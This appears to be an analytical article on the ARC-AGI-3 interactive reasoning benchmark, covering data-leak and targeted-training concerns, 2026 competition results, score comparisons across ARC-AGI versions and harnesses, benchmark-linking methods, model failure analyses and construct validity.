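ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private environments for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. According to the paper, ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder, use a wider range of mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, and combine rules more deeply. In the invented calculation, the private games would test ideas that aren't on the list of 200, and someone generating imitations of the public games would not know which ideas to add.

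This protection depends on how much the private games differ from the public ones, which outsiders can't check. One developer in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly. This could be because the private games are different in kind, or because of chance variation between runs.

ARC Prize also keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard, because it can't rule out that developers used the public games to build their systems. This is sensible given the scores that developers report themselves. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's community leaderboard listed public-set results of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100.0%, while the best official score was 30.2%. Part of this gap comes from the harnesses and part from the games themselves, but nobody can say how much comes from developers having access to the games while building their systems.

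NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. This comparison, like the one Strands Agents made, is fair only if both scores come from the same environments.

### The risk of testing over an API

To test a frontier model, ARC Prize has to send each frame of a game to the company that runs the model. The company doesn't receive the game's code, but it could store the frames and the model's actions and train on them. Its next model might then learn the goal and which keys to press. ARC Prize considers this risk small but calls the set semi-private because of it.

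An interactive environment reveals only the levels that a model reaches, whereas a static puzzle is fully revealed the first time it is sent to a model. The semi-private set has therefore become less private as models have improved. In March 2026, no model scored above 1%, so the companies can have received little beyond the early levels. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, which required finishing practically every level. ARC Prize published twelve runs of Astra on this set, so nearly all of it has now passed through OpenAI's servers, along with winning moves.

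Leaks would have to be extensive to explain a large rise in scores. Each of the 55 environments adds at most 1.8 percentage points, so a model that had memorized ten of them perfectly could gain no more than about 18 points. A leak also can't explain a good result from the first of a company's models to get far into the games, because none of its earlier models had reached those levels.

The fully private set avoids the problem because ARC Prize never sends it to an outside model, so the most capable models can't take it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could take both sets on ARC Prize's own computers. Suppose the developer of such a model had earlier received the semi-private games through its own API. A much higher score on the semi-private set than on the fully private one would then suggest a leak, provided people found the two sets equally hard.

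### A competition for specialists

Official runs are meant for models that nobody has prepared for the test, but the yearly competition invites systems built for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built and run under strict limits on computation, so they show how far deliberate specialization can go.

Under the 2026 rules, entries have no internet access while they play, so they can't use models such as GPT or Claude. Competitors must use open models and limited hardware, and must publish their solutions before they receive official private scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes for the interactive games, including a $700,000 Grand Prize for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

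Training on generated tasks is an accepted method in these competitions. The NVIDIA team NVARC won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 24%, using a small language model of 4 billion parameters and large amounts of generated data. The team also trained the model briefly on each new puzzle's examples during the test, a technique called test-time training. Because the team used both methods, the result doesn't show how much the generated data contributed.

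The first milestone winners of the 2026 competition, in June, relied less on tailoring than one might expect. ARC Prize describes their methods:

- **The Duck**, by Tufa Labs, used the open model Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters. The model could view the board as an image, as a grid of characters or in zoomed-in sections, and wrote its own code. When the history grew too long, the software dropped the oldest messages.
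- **Reki** showed images of recent frames to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. The model described what had changed and planned its next one to four actions. It also kept notes, which it revised about every ten steps.
- **forge** used the same model in much the same way. It could also generate several candidate actions and let an arbiter choose between them, but its best run had all this extra machinery switched off.

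Tufa Labs found that handmade tools made its model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. The best forge run supports this, since it also did without such tools. These are developers' reports rather than controlled experiments, but they suggest that general improvements in open models mattered more in June than knowledge of the format. Tufa Labs had already learned that a narrow trick may stop working. In an interview with Scarfe, Dries Smit said the performance of his search program, which won the 2025 preview, collapsed once the score took the number of actions into account.

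ARC Prize announced the final results on 4 December 2026. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small news site Paktechstan. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, came second. The initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), puts Chen 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of NVIDIA's team NVARC3. If the winning score is right, Chen scored 71.16% and NVARC3 59.30%.

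The 72.56% is somewhat uncertain because the press release gives only the gaps, and Faisal makes at least one mistake, assigning the 90 papers of the 2025 competition to 2024. But the two accounts agree that 91.25% won the ARC-AGI-2 track, and the press release's team counts for the two tracks add up to Faisal's total of 8,466.

Nobody won the Grand Prize, but the winning score is high for a system that runs offline. It shows that a system can finish most of a private set in a reasonable number of actions without a frontier model. Three months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with the Standard harness. The two scores don't show that the Tufa Labs system plays better than Astra in that harness, because the competitors played different environments and could add whatever software they liked.

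This could mean that Tufa Labs had specialized in the format, or that open models had become good enough to learn the games with little help. The June reports suggest the models had improved, but the team may have changed its approach by November. The rules require open code, so other researchers can test the two explanations by running the winning system on different interactive games, such as AutumnBench. If it did about as well there relative to people, its skill would extend beyond ARC-AGI-3. If its score collapsed, that would show that specialization can produce a high score even on hidden games.

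The evidence for specialization is stronger in the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed the 85% threshold for that track's Grand Prize. Opus 5 had scored 90.4% in July, so a purpose-built offline system now matches a frontier model on these puzzles. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small has very little general knowledge, so most of its score must come from training on this kind of puzzle.

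### Have laboratories trained on similar games?

Suspicion of targeted training arose in July 2026, when Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the ARC-AGI-3 record. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. The company could have paid people to label useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, or rewarded the model in training for exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic has not explained the gain, and The Decoder presents targeted training only as a plausible cause.

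ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 solved five environments that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. In its replays, the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. Better reasoning would produce this behaviour, but training on many similar puzzles might also produce it.

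The main evidence for targeted training is Opus 5's weaker performance on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, although it was well ahead of Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it fell behind Opus 4.8 on the game with the less familiar combination of rules. Ning said this pattern would fit training on data from the same genre, but that Witness can't be used to determine what data Anthropic used.

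Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an exception. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved across Witness, but by much less.

Comparing the sizes of the two gains can mislead, because the same improvement in ability can raise scores by different amounts. Under the Rasch model, an AI system whose ability rises from 2 units below a benchmark's difficulty to exactly that difficulty gains 38 points. On an easier benchmark, where it starts 1 unit above the difficulty, the same improvement adds only 22 points. A smaller gain on Witness could therefore come from a purely general improvement. This effect less easily explains why Opus 5 clearly led Fable-class models on one test and tied with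 Fable 5 on the other.

Ning expects laboratories to train for ARC-AGI-3 first, because it is the most prominent test of interactive reasoning, and then for a widening range of similar tasks. He compares this to coding, where models first mastered small benchmarks such as HumanEval and later became useful programming agents. If he is right, targeted training could eventually lead to broad ability, but scores on the best-known test would improve first.

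The most direct evidence would be the training data. An outside auditor with access to it could search for 64-by-64 grids, the benchmark's action commands and programs that generate similar games. Anthropic and other developers could also publicly list the game environments they train on. Without either, researchers can test models on many new games that vary the format and the rules separately. If a model does well on new rules in ARC-AGI-3's format but much worse on the same rules in another format that people find equally easy, it has probably been trained on ARC-AGI-3's format. Kamradt's objection to relying on one unusual game applies here too, so such a study would need dozens of games and would have to report the result for each.

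Researchers could also create the effect on purpose. They could train one copy of an open model on generated imitations of the public games and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then have both play the fully private set and a collection of quite different games. The difference in scores between the copies would show how many points such training can add and how much of the gain carries over to the different games. It would also show whether the practice could explain a jump of 20 or 30 points, though it would not prove that a particular company had done this.

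## Comparing scores across ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Because the model was the same, the difference comes from the tests and the testing conditions. Comparing scores across the versions therefore requires knowing what each percentage measures and which setup produced it.

### The record scores

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model for each version and is the source for most of the 2026 scores below. The scores for o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize and OpenAI published the December 2025 scores, and the consultancy IntuitionLabs lists the February 2026 score. The table includes a few scores that were not records, such as GPT-5.5's, because they help show the trend. A dash marks an unknown cost.

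| Version | Date | Model or team | Score | Test set | Setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Jul 2024 | MindsAI | Over 40% | Private | Offline competition | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Semi-private | Within the $10,000 limit | About $20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | o3 | 87.5% | Semi-private | 172 times the computation | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Over 90% | Semi-private | Model alone | About 1/390 of o3's best run |
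| ARC-AGI-1 | Jun 2026 | Fable 5 | 98.5% | Semi-private | Model alone | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Private | Offline competition | $0.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | Model alone | $2.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Semi-private | Poetiq's harness | About $30 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private | Model alone | – |
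| ARC-AGI-2 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Semi-private | Model alone | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | Model alone | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (rescored) | Semi-private | Standard | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Semi-private | Standard | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May or June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Semi-private | Standard | About $10,000 |
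| ARC-AGI-3 | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Standard | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private | Standard | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Adapter | $18,817 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Semi-private | Adapter | – |

The two o3 scores come from the same 100 puzzles. The more expensive run used 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one, which would cost about $3,400 per puzzle, or $344,000 in total, at the same price per unit of computation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize later made an exception for Astra. A year after o3, OpenAI reported a higher score at a tiny fraction of the cost, so the record score alone understates the progress on ARC-AGI-1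 in 2025.

The dates are approximate because ARC Prize seems to list models by release date. It lists Anthropic's Fable 5 under 9 June 2026, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize at first declined to test the model because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed the private puzzles. Fable 5 later received scores on the first two versions, but ARC Prize's table still has none for ARC-AGI-3. A better model may therefore already have existed when Sol set the ARC-AGI-3 record of 7.8% in July.

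The early ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't fully comparable with one another either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization had changed the prompt and did not retest six earlier models. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% could come from the new prompt.

A larger problem is that ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced each score in its ARC-AGI-3 column. The column lists Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness alongside GPT-6's 99.95% from the Adapter harness. It also lists 72.44% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which would have been a record on the Standard harness. That score more likely came from the Adapter harness, but readers can't confirm this from the table.

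Newer Standard scores are uncertain for the same reason. Faisal reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness. ARC Prize's table lists 97.72% and 100.00% for these models, so it doesn't confirm either figure. Faisal's Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon do match the table, which makes the Standard scores more believable. But their only source is a small news site that got another fact about the competition wrong. The table of records above omits them, so its highest Standard score is the 62.7% that ARC Prize published.

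### Astra and Sol on the same harness

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which suggests that the score rose by 92 points to almost thirteen times the old one, but the two scores came from different harnesses.

On the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Buntz (2026) avoided the mistake in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, which gives both of Astra's scores with their setups from the start.

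Scores with the providers' own memory features are harder to compare, because ARC Prize has not published an Adapter score for Sol. The closest substitute is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured on the public set with its two settings. Astra's 99.9% is 62 points higher, but on different environments. The two fairer comparisons give gains of about 55 and 62 points. Both gains are large, but about a third of the 92-point gap comes from changing the harness between the two tests.

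Astra beat the previous record by 32.5 points on the Standard harness, not 55. Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.16% in July.

### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

The 84.7-point difference between Sol's two scores has no clear meaning. On ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% means that Sol solved the equivalent of about 111 of 120 puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, a model could get 7.8% by completing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people need. It could also get 7.8% by matching human efficiency on levels worth 7.8% of the total weight and failing the rest. Sol's low score came mostly from unfinished levels, but a reader can't tell this from the percentage.

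Human results also differ: people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and succeeded in 62% of attempts on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI estimates that they average about 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 environments. A score of 70% is therefore below the human figure usually given for ARC-AGI-1 but above the average tester's on ARC-AGI-2.

Budgets vary even more. According to the ARC Prize leaderboard notes, competition entries get $50 of computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The $10,000 limit allows about $83 per puzzle on a set of that size, or about $182 per environment across the 55 semi-private environments of ARC-AGI-3. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 per environment. An environment takes far more work than a puzzle, so the higher cost doesn't mean the model was less efficient. But a score that cost $0.20 per task is useful for different practical decisions than one that cost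 hundreds of dollars per task.

The benchmarks also differ in how long a model keeps its private reasoning. In a grid puzzle, it can use all of that reasoning until it submits an answer, whereas the Standard harness discards it after every move. Sol's drop from 92.5% to 7.8% therefore reflects both the difficulty of learning by acting and the loss of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's experiment with its two settings suggests that this loss accounted for a large part of the drop.

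### How long each version lasted

The time from release until a system reaches a fixed threshold is easier to compare than the percentages themselves. A natural threshold is 85%, ARC Prize's target for its Grand Prize on the grid puzzles. The first version appeared in November 2019. According to ARC Prize's *Blog*, the second launched on 24 March 2025 and the third on 25 March 2026.

| Version | What counts | First score of about 85% or more | Time from release |
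|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Any amount of computation | o3, 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years and 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Ordinary budget | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 86.2%, December 2025 at the latest | Up to 6 years and 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frontier models | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Offline competition | Yi-Chia Chen, 91.25%, December 2026 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |
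| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | None known by early December 2026 | More than 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Any harness, public set | Human Intelligence Harness, 95.3%, April 2026 | 20 days |

The last row shows that a benchmark's lifetime means little without a rule for which setup counts. A result on the Human Intelligence Harness, ARC Prize's own demonstration, wouldn't reasonably count as the end of the benchmark, so the choice is between the two official harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 lasted five months on one of them. On the other, Standard, it could still separate the best models more than eight months after launch, although it was close to the threshold there too if Faisal's 81.2% is correct.

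How long ARC-AGI-2 lasted also depends on the exact threshold. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, just below a strict 85%. Fable 5 passed that threshold with 89.2%, and ARC Prize dates the model to June 2026, so using the strict threshold would extend the benchmark's life to as much as 15 months. Counting outside harnesses would shorten it again, because IntuitionLabs lists higher scores by April 2026 for systems from the companies Imbue (95.1%) and Confluence Lab (97.9%).

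The trend in how long the versions lasted depends as much on the starting point as on the setup. Measured from release, they lasted five years, eleven months and five months. Measured from the start of each ARC Prize competition or preview, they lasted six, eleven and fourteen months, so the trend reverses. ARC-AGI-1 came out years before reasoning models existed, and o3's result came six months after ARC Prize began its large competition in June 2024. Developers could try three ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, almost fourteen months before Astra's result.

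Neither series is clearly the right one, because researchers had worked on ARC-AGI-1 before June 2024, including in the 2020 competition, and the 2025 preview contained only a few early games. With only three benchmarks and such different starting conditions, the times can't establish that each new version is saturated faster than the last. They do show that a benchmark can be saturated quickly even if models score poorly at launch, since all the frontier models tested on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored below 1%.

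The 85% threshold is stricter on ARC-AGI-3. To reach it, a model that completes every level and is equally efficient on each can use at most 8.5% more actions than people. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the amount of reasoning before each answer doesn't affect the score, as long as the model stays within the budget.

### One model on all three versions

Testing one model on every version removes differences between models as a factor. Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored well above the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2 and far below the average on ARC-AGI-3, to the extent that the public human results apply to the private environments. Comparing each score with those of people who took the same kind of test is more informative than the 84.7-point difference between the two scores.

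Sol's 7.8% was about five times the previous ARC-AGI-3 record. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "at once so high and so low", depending on whether one compares it with other AI systems or with people.

Even a single row of ARC Prize's table can mix conditions. Opus 5's row lists 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time to run ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, while the 90.4% came from maximum effort. At high effort, the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2. That difference is small, but effort changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness by tens of points.

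Model rankings can also be compared across versions, since they don't depend on the unit of measurement. In ARC Prize's table, 19 models have scores on all three versions. For these models, Spearman's rank correlation between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is about 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Models that do better on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles therefore usually do better on ARC-AGI-3's games. The mixture of harnesses probably inflates the correlation, because many of the strongest models were also the ones with an Adapter score.

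There are large exceptions. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored between 61.3% and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Mercury scored 0.17%, Haiku 2.82% and Grok 10.05%. Different harnesses might explain part of these differences, but not the gap between Sol and Opus 5. Both used the Standard harness, and Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 despite scoring slightly lower on ARC-AGI-2.

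The order of the models also stops being informative once a test is saturated. Ten models in the table score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but they are not equally good, since their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%. They may all fail the same one or two ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If so, the missing 1.5% could reflect something odd about those puzzles rather than a limit on ability.

### Placing different tests on one scale

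Researchers can go further than comparing orders if enough models have taken more than one of the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale in this way. It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which uses this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula can also be turned around to get from a score $p$ to the distance between model and benchmark:

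$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$$

Suppose model A scores 73% on test X and 27% on test Y, and $\alpha_b$ is 1 for both. Model A's capability is then 1 unit above the difficulty of X and 1 unit below that of Y, so Y is 2 units harder than X. Model B has taken only Y and scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of Y. That is 2 units above the difficulty of X, so the formula predicts that model B would score 88% on X. Model A's scores on both tests link them, so A and B can be compared even though B never took X.

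The real calculation fits all models and benchmarks together, choosing the values whose predictions come closest to the known scores. As with Elo ratings, the scale has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every $\alpha_b$ changes no prediction, so Epoch AI has to set both by convention. On its scale, GPT-5 is at 150 and GPT-6 Astra is at 167, which MindStudio, a software company, describes as a record. Readers can compare this 17-point gap with the gap between two other models, but it doesn't mean that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

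Linking works only if the models have informative scores on both tests. The next table tries it on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, again with $\alpha_b$ set to 1:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Extra difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 92.5% | 7.8% | 5.0 units |
| Opus 5 at high effort, Standard | 88.3% | 30.2% | 2.9 units |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 95.0% | 62.7% | 2.4 units |
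| GPT-6 Astra, Adapter | 95.0% | 99.9% | −4.0 units |

The method does not work well here, because the last column should contain roughly the same number in every row and it doesn't. ARC-AGI-3 looks much harder than ARC-AGI-2 based on Sol's scores, but much easier based on Astra's scores with the Adapter harness. An index would have to treat the two harnesses as separate tests, since a single difficulty value can't describe both.

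Giving each benchmark its own $\alpha_b$ would improve the fit for the other rows, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 may rise more steeply. But no choice of $\alpha_b$ can make Sol better than Opus 5 on one test and worse on the other, because the formula gives each model only one capability value. The reversal on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to a few puzzles and could be chance. The difference on ARC-AGI-3 is much too large to be chance, and a single number for general capability does not capture it.

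A separate problem is that the formula magnifies small differences between scores near the ends of the scale. On ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 99.09% and GPT-6 scores 99.95%. The difference is less than one percentage point, about half the value of a single environment, but the formula converts it to 2.9 units, as large as the gap between 19% and 81%. The formula gives GPT-6.2, which scores 100.00%, an infinite capability.

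The same thing happens near zero. When ARC Prize announced Opus 4.8's 1.5%, one reader asked what the margin of error was and whether such low scores could show that any model was ahead. The formula puts GPT-5.5, at 0.43%, about 0.9 units above Opus 4.7, at 0.18%, which is the same distance as between 39% and 61%. But the actual difference in ARC Prize's results is equivalent to about three introductory levels in the whole semi-private set.

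A statistical fit can reduce the distortion from scores near 0% or 100% by giving them little weight, but those scores then contribute almost nothing to linking the versions. Of the 19 models with scores on all three versions, only Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are between 10% and 90% on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's table doesn't show which harness they used. An index can link these two versions through other benchmarks on which many models get mid-range scores. Testing more mid-range models on both versions with the same harness would show more directly how much harder ARC-AGI-3's games are than ARC-AGI-2's puzzles.

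## What a high score does and does not show

An ARC-AGI-3 score reduces thousands of actions to one percentage, so two models can get similar scores for different reasons. ARC Prize records every action and any reasoning the model returns. Researchers can use these replays to check whether a model that completed a game understood it.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The team wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common kinds of mistake.

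Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how it could help them win. In cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 soon identified that one key turned a container and another applied paint. To form a plan, it also had to infer that the container's direction determines where the paint goes, and that the target in the corner shows where the paint should be. It never did, and it scored 0% on the game.

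It came closer in cn04. By step 23 it had correctly worked out that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal, and by step 60 it was tracking a sign of progress that did not exist.

The models also wrongly applied rules from other games that looked similar. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or as Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour, and spent its actions testing those games' rules.

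Models also drew false conclusions from completing levels. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions with a false theory of what a click did, and scored 2.04% on the game. The first of the seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, or 3.57%, so Opus 4.7 received about 57% of the credit for that level, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. In ar25, it correctly understood the mirrored movement in the first level but scored only 0.15%. Completing a level is therefore uncertain evidence of understanding, even with a penalty for wasted actions. A high score is harder to get with a false theory, because later levels carry more weight and the theory usually fails there, as it did in the second level of ka59.

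The two models also had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on one theory and kept to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but did not commit to the right one. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes this as a difference in compression, meaning reducing many observations to a few rules. This difference cannot be inferred from their scores of 0.18% and 0.43%.

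The study covered in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* tested two models, and the next ones behaved differently. ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them more like pictures. The study may therefore give less support than The Decoder expected to critics who say that language models only match patterns and lack real understanding.

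### Astra's notes and its use of actions

GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented as it played. One note in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Another lists the coordinates of the controls that make such changes. In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

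ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Astra's notes connect controls, effects and plans, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. They record Astra's conclusions but not how it reached them, so they can't show whether it worked out a rule from scratch or recognized it from training.

Astra went further when ARC Prize ran it in the *PRO-LONG* harness, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A similar check might have kept Opus 4.7 from its false theory in ka59.

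In the Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical successful player. Its score reflects little of this lead because each level's score is capped at 115%. Without the cap, using half as many actions as the baseline would earn 400% on a level.

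This result surprised ARC Prize. Before the launch, it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because an AI system that solved an environment might still need much more exploration than a person. Brute-force methods do need more, but ARC Prize found that frontier models' results were closer to all or nothing, because once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

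The cut-off at five times the human baseline may exaggerate this pattern, because it excludes slower successes from the official results. But it can't explain why Astra used only about half as many actions as people.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. Its maximum-effort run in the Adapter harness cost about $315 per environment, roughly 25 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers per attempted game before bonuses. Most of the testers' fee paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

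### Does the test measure general learning ability?

Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The "construct" is something, such as intelligence or anxiety, that testers can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour.

A test's scores can depend on something other than the ability it is meant to measure. For example, an arithmetic test made up of long written problems partly measures reading. A test can also cover too little of the ability, as an arithmetic test would if it contained only addition. ARC Prize claims to measure how well a system learns and acts in situations that are new to it, so both problems could arise.

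There is a good case that ARC-AGI-3 measures at least part of this ability. Players can't memorize the private games in advance, as ARC Prize points out, and they have to discover the rules and the goal before they can plan. People manage this without special training. The replays also show something of how a system earned its score, which is evidence that few benchmarks offer. Astra's notes contain the rules and plans that the designers wanted players to form, while the reasoning of the low-scoring models often lacks them.

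ARC Prize also argues that agents will face the same demands outside the test. An agent may have to use an unfamiliar website or an internal tool that nobody has described to it. It might learn what a button does without understanding how pressing it fits into the whole task, much as Opus 4.7 did in cd82.

However, the scores depend on more than the model's ability to learn. Changing the harness alone changed Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort, and practice on similar games could also raise a score.

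The test also covers a narrow range of situations. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and that its mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended.

In a deterministic game, one press can show what a key does in a given state. If one key instead worked 70% of the time and another 50%, a player would need about 90 presses of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Learning under such conditions requires judging how much evidence is enough, a skill that ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests. Determinism also makes it easier to write an exact simulation of a game and search it for a solution.

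A closed goal means that every level has a win condition that software can check. The player has to discover the goal, but the level ends when it succeeds, so it knows it has won. Someone who writes a report or designs an experiment gets no such signal and has to decide what would count as a good result and when they have achieved it.

Every game also uses the same visual format, a 64-by-64 grid with a handful of commands. A system that is good at reading such grids can use that skill in all 135 environments, but a high score doesn't show that it can learn equally well from speech, long documents or physical objects.

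Finally, people can solve most of the games within minutes, so a high score is little evidence that a system can learn a job over several months, or keep to a plan when other people interrupt or change their minds.

These limits matter more for machines than for people. A machine can be good at one kind of task, as Deep Blue was at chess, without having the broad ability that the same skill would suggest in a person.

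### The moving target

Another objection is to how ARC Prize chooses tasks. Each version of the benchmark has contained tasks that people could do and AI systems at the time mostly couldn't. When AI systems catch up, ARC Prize releases a new version. This procedure would produce a gap between human and AI scores at launch even if people and AI were equally able overall.

Suppose there are 1,000 types of task. People can do 600 of them and AI can do 600, with only as much overlap as chance would suggest. Each can then do 240 types that the other can't. A benchmark that uses only the 240 types that people can do and AI can't would give people 100% and AI 0%.

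ARC Prize's published rules require each game to withstand random play and be solvable by people, but they don't require frontier models to fail it. ARC Prize selects for difficulty to AI when it chooses the kind of task. It describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as easy for people but hard for "today's AI", and says that its benchmarks have to advance along with AI.

ARC Prize replies that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For this purpose it makes sense to look for tasks that favour people. The definition covers every human skill, so one type of task that people learn easily and AI can't learn is enough to show that AI hasn't met it, regardless of the 240 types on which AI does better.

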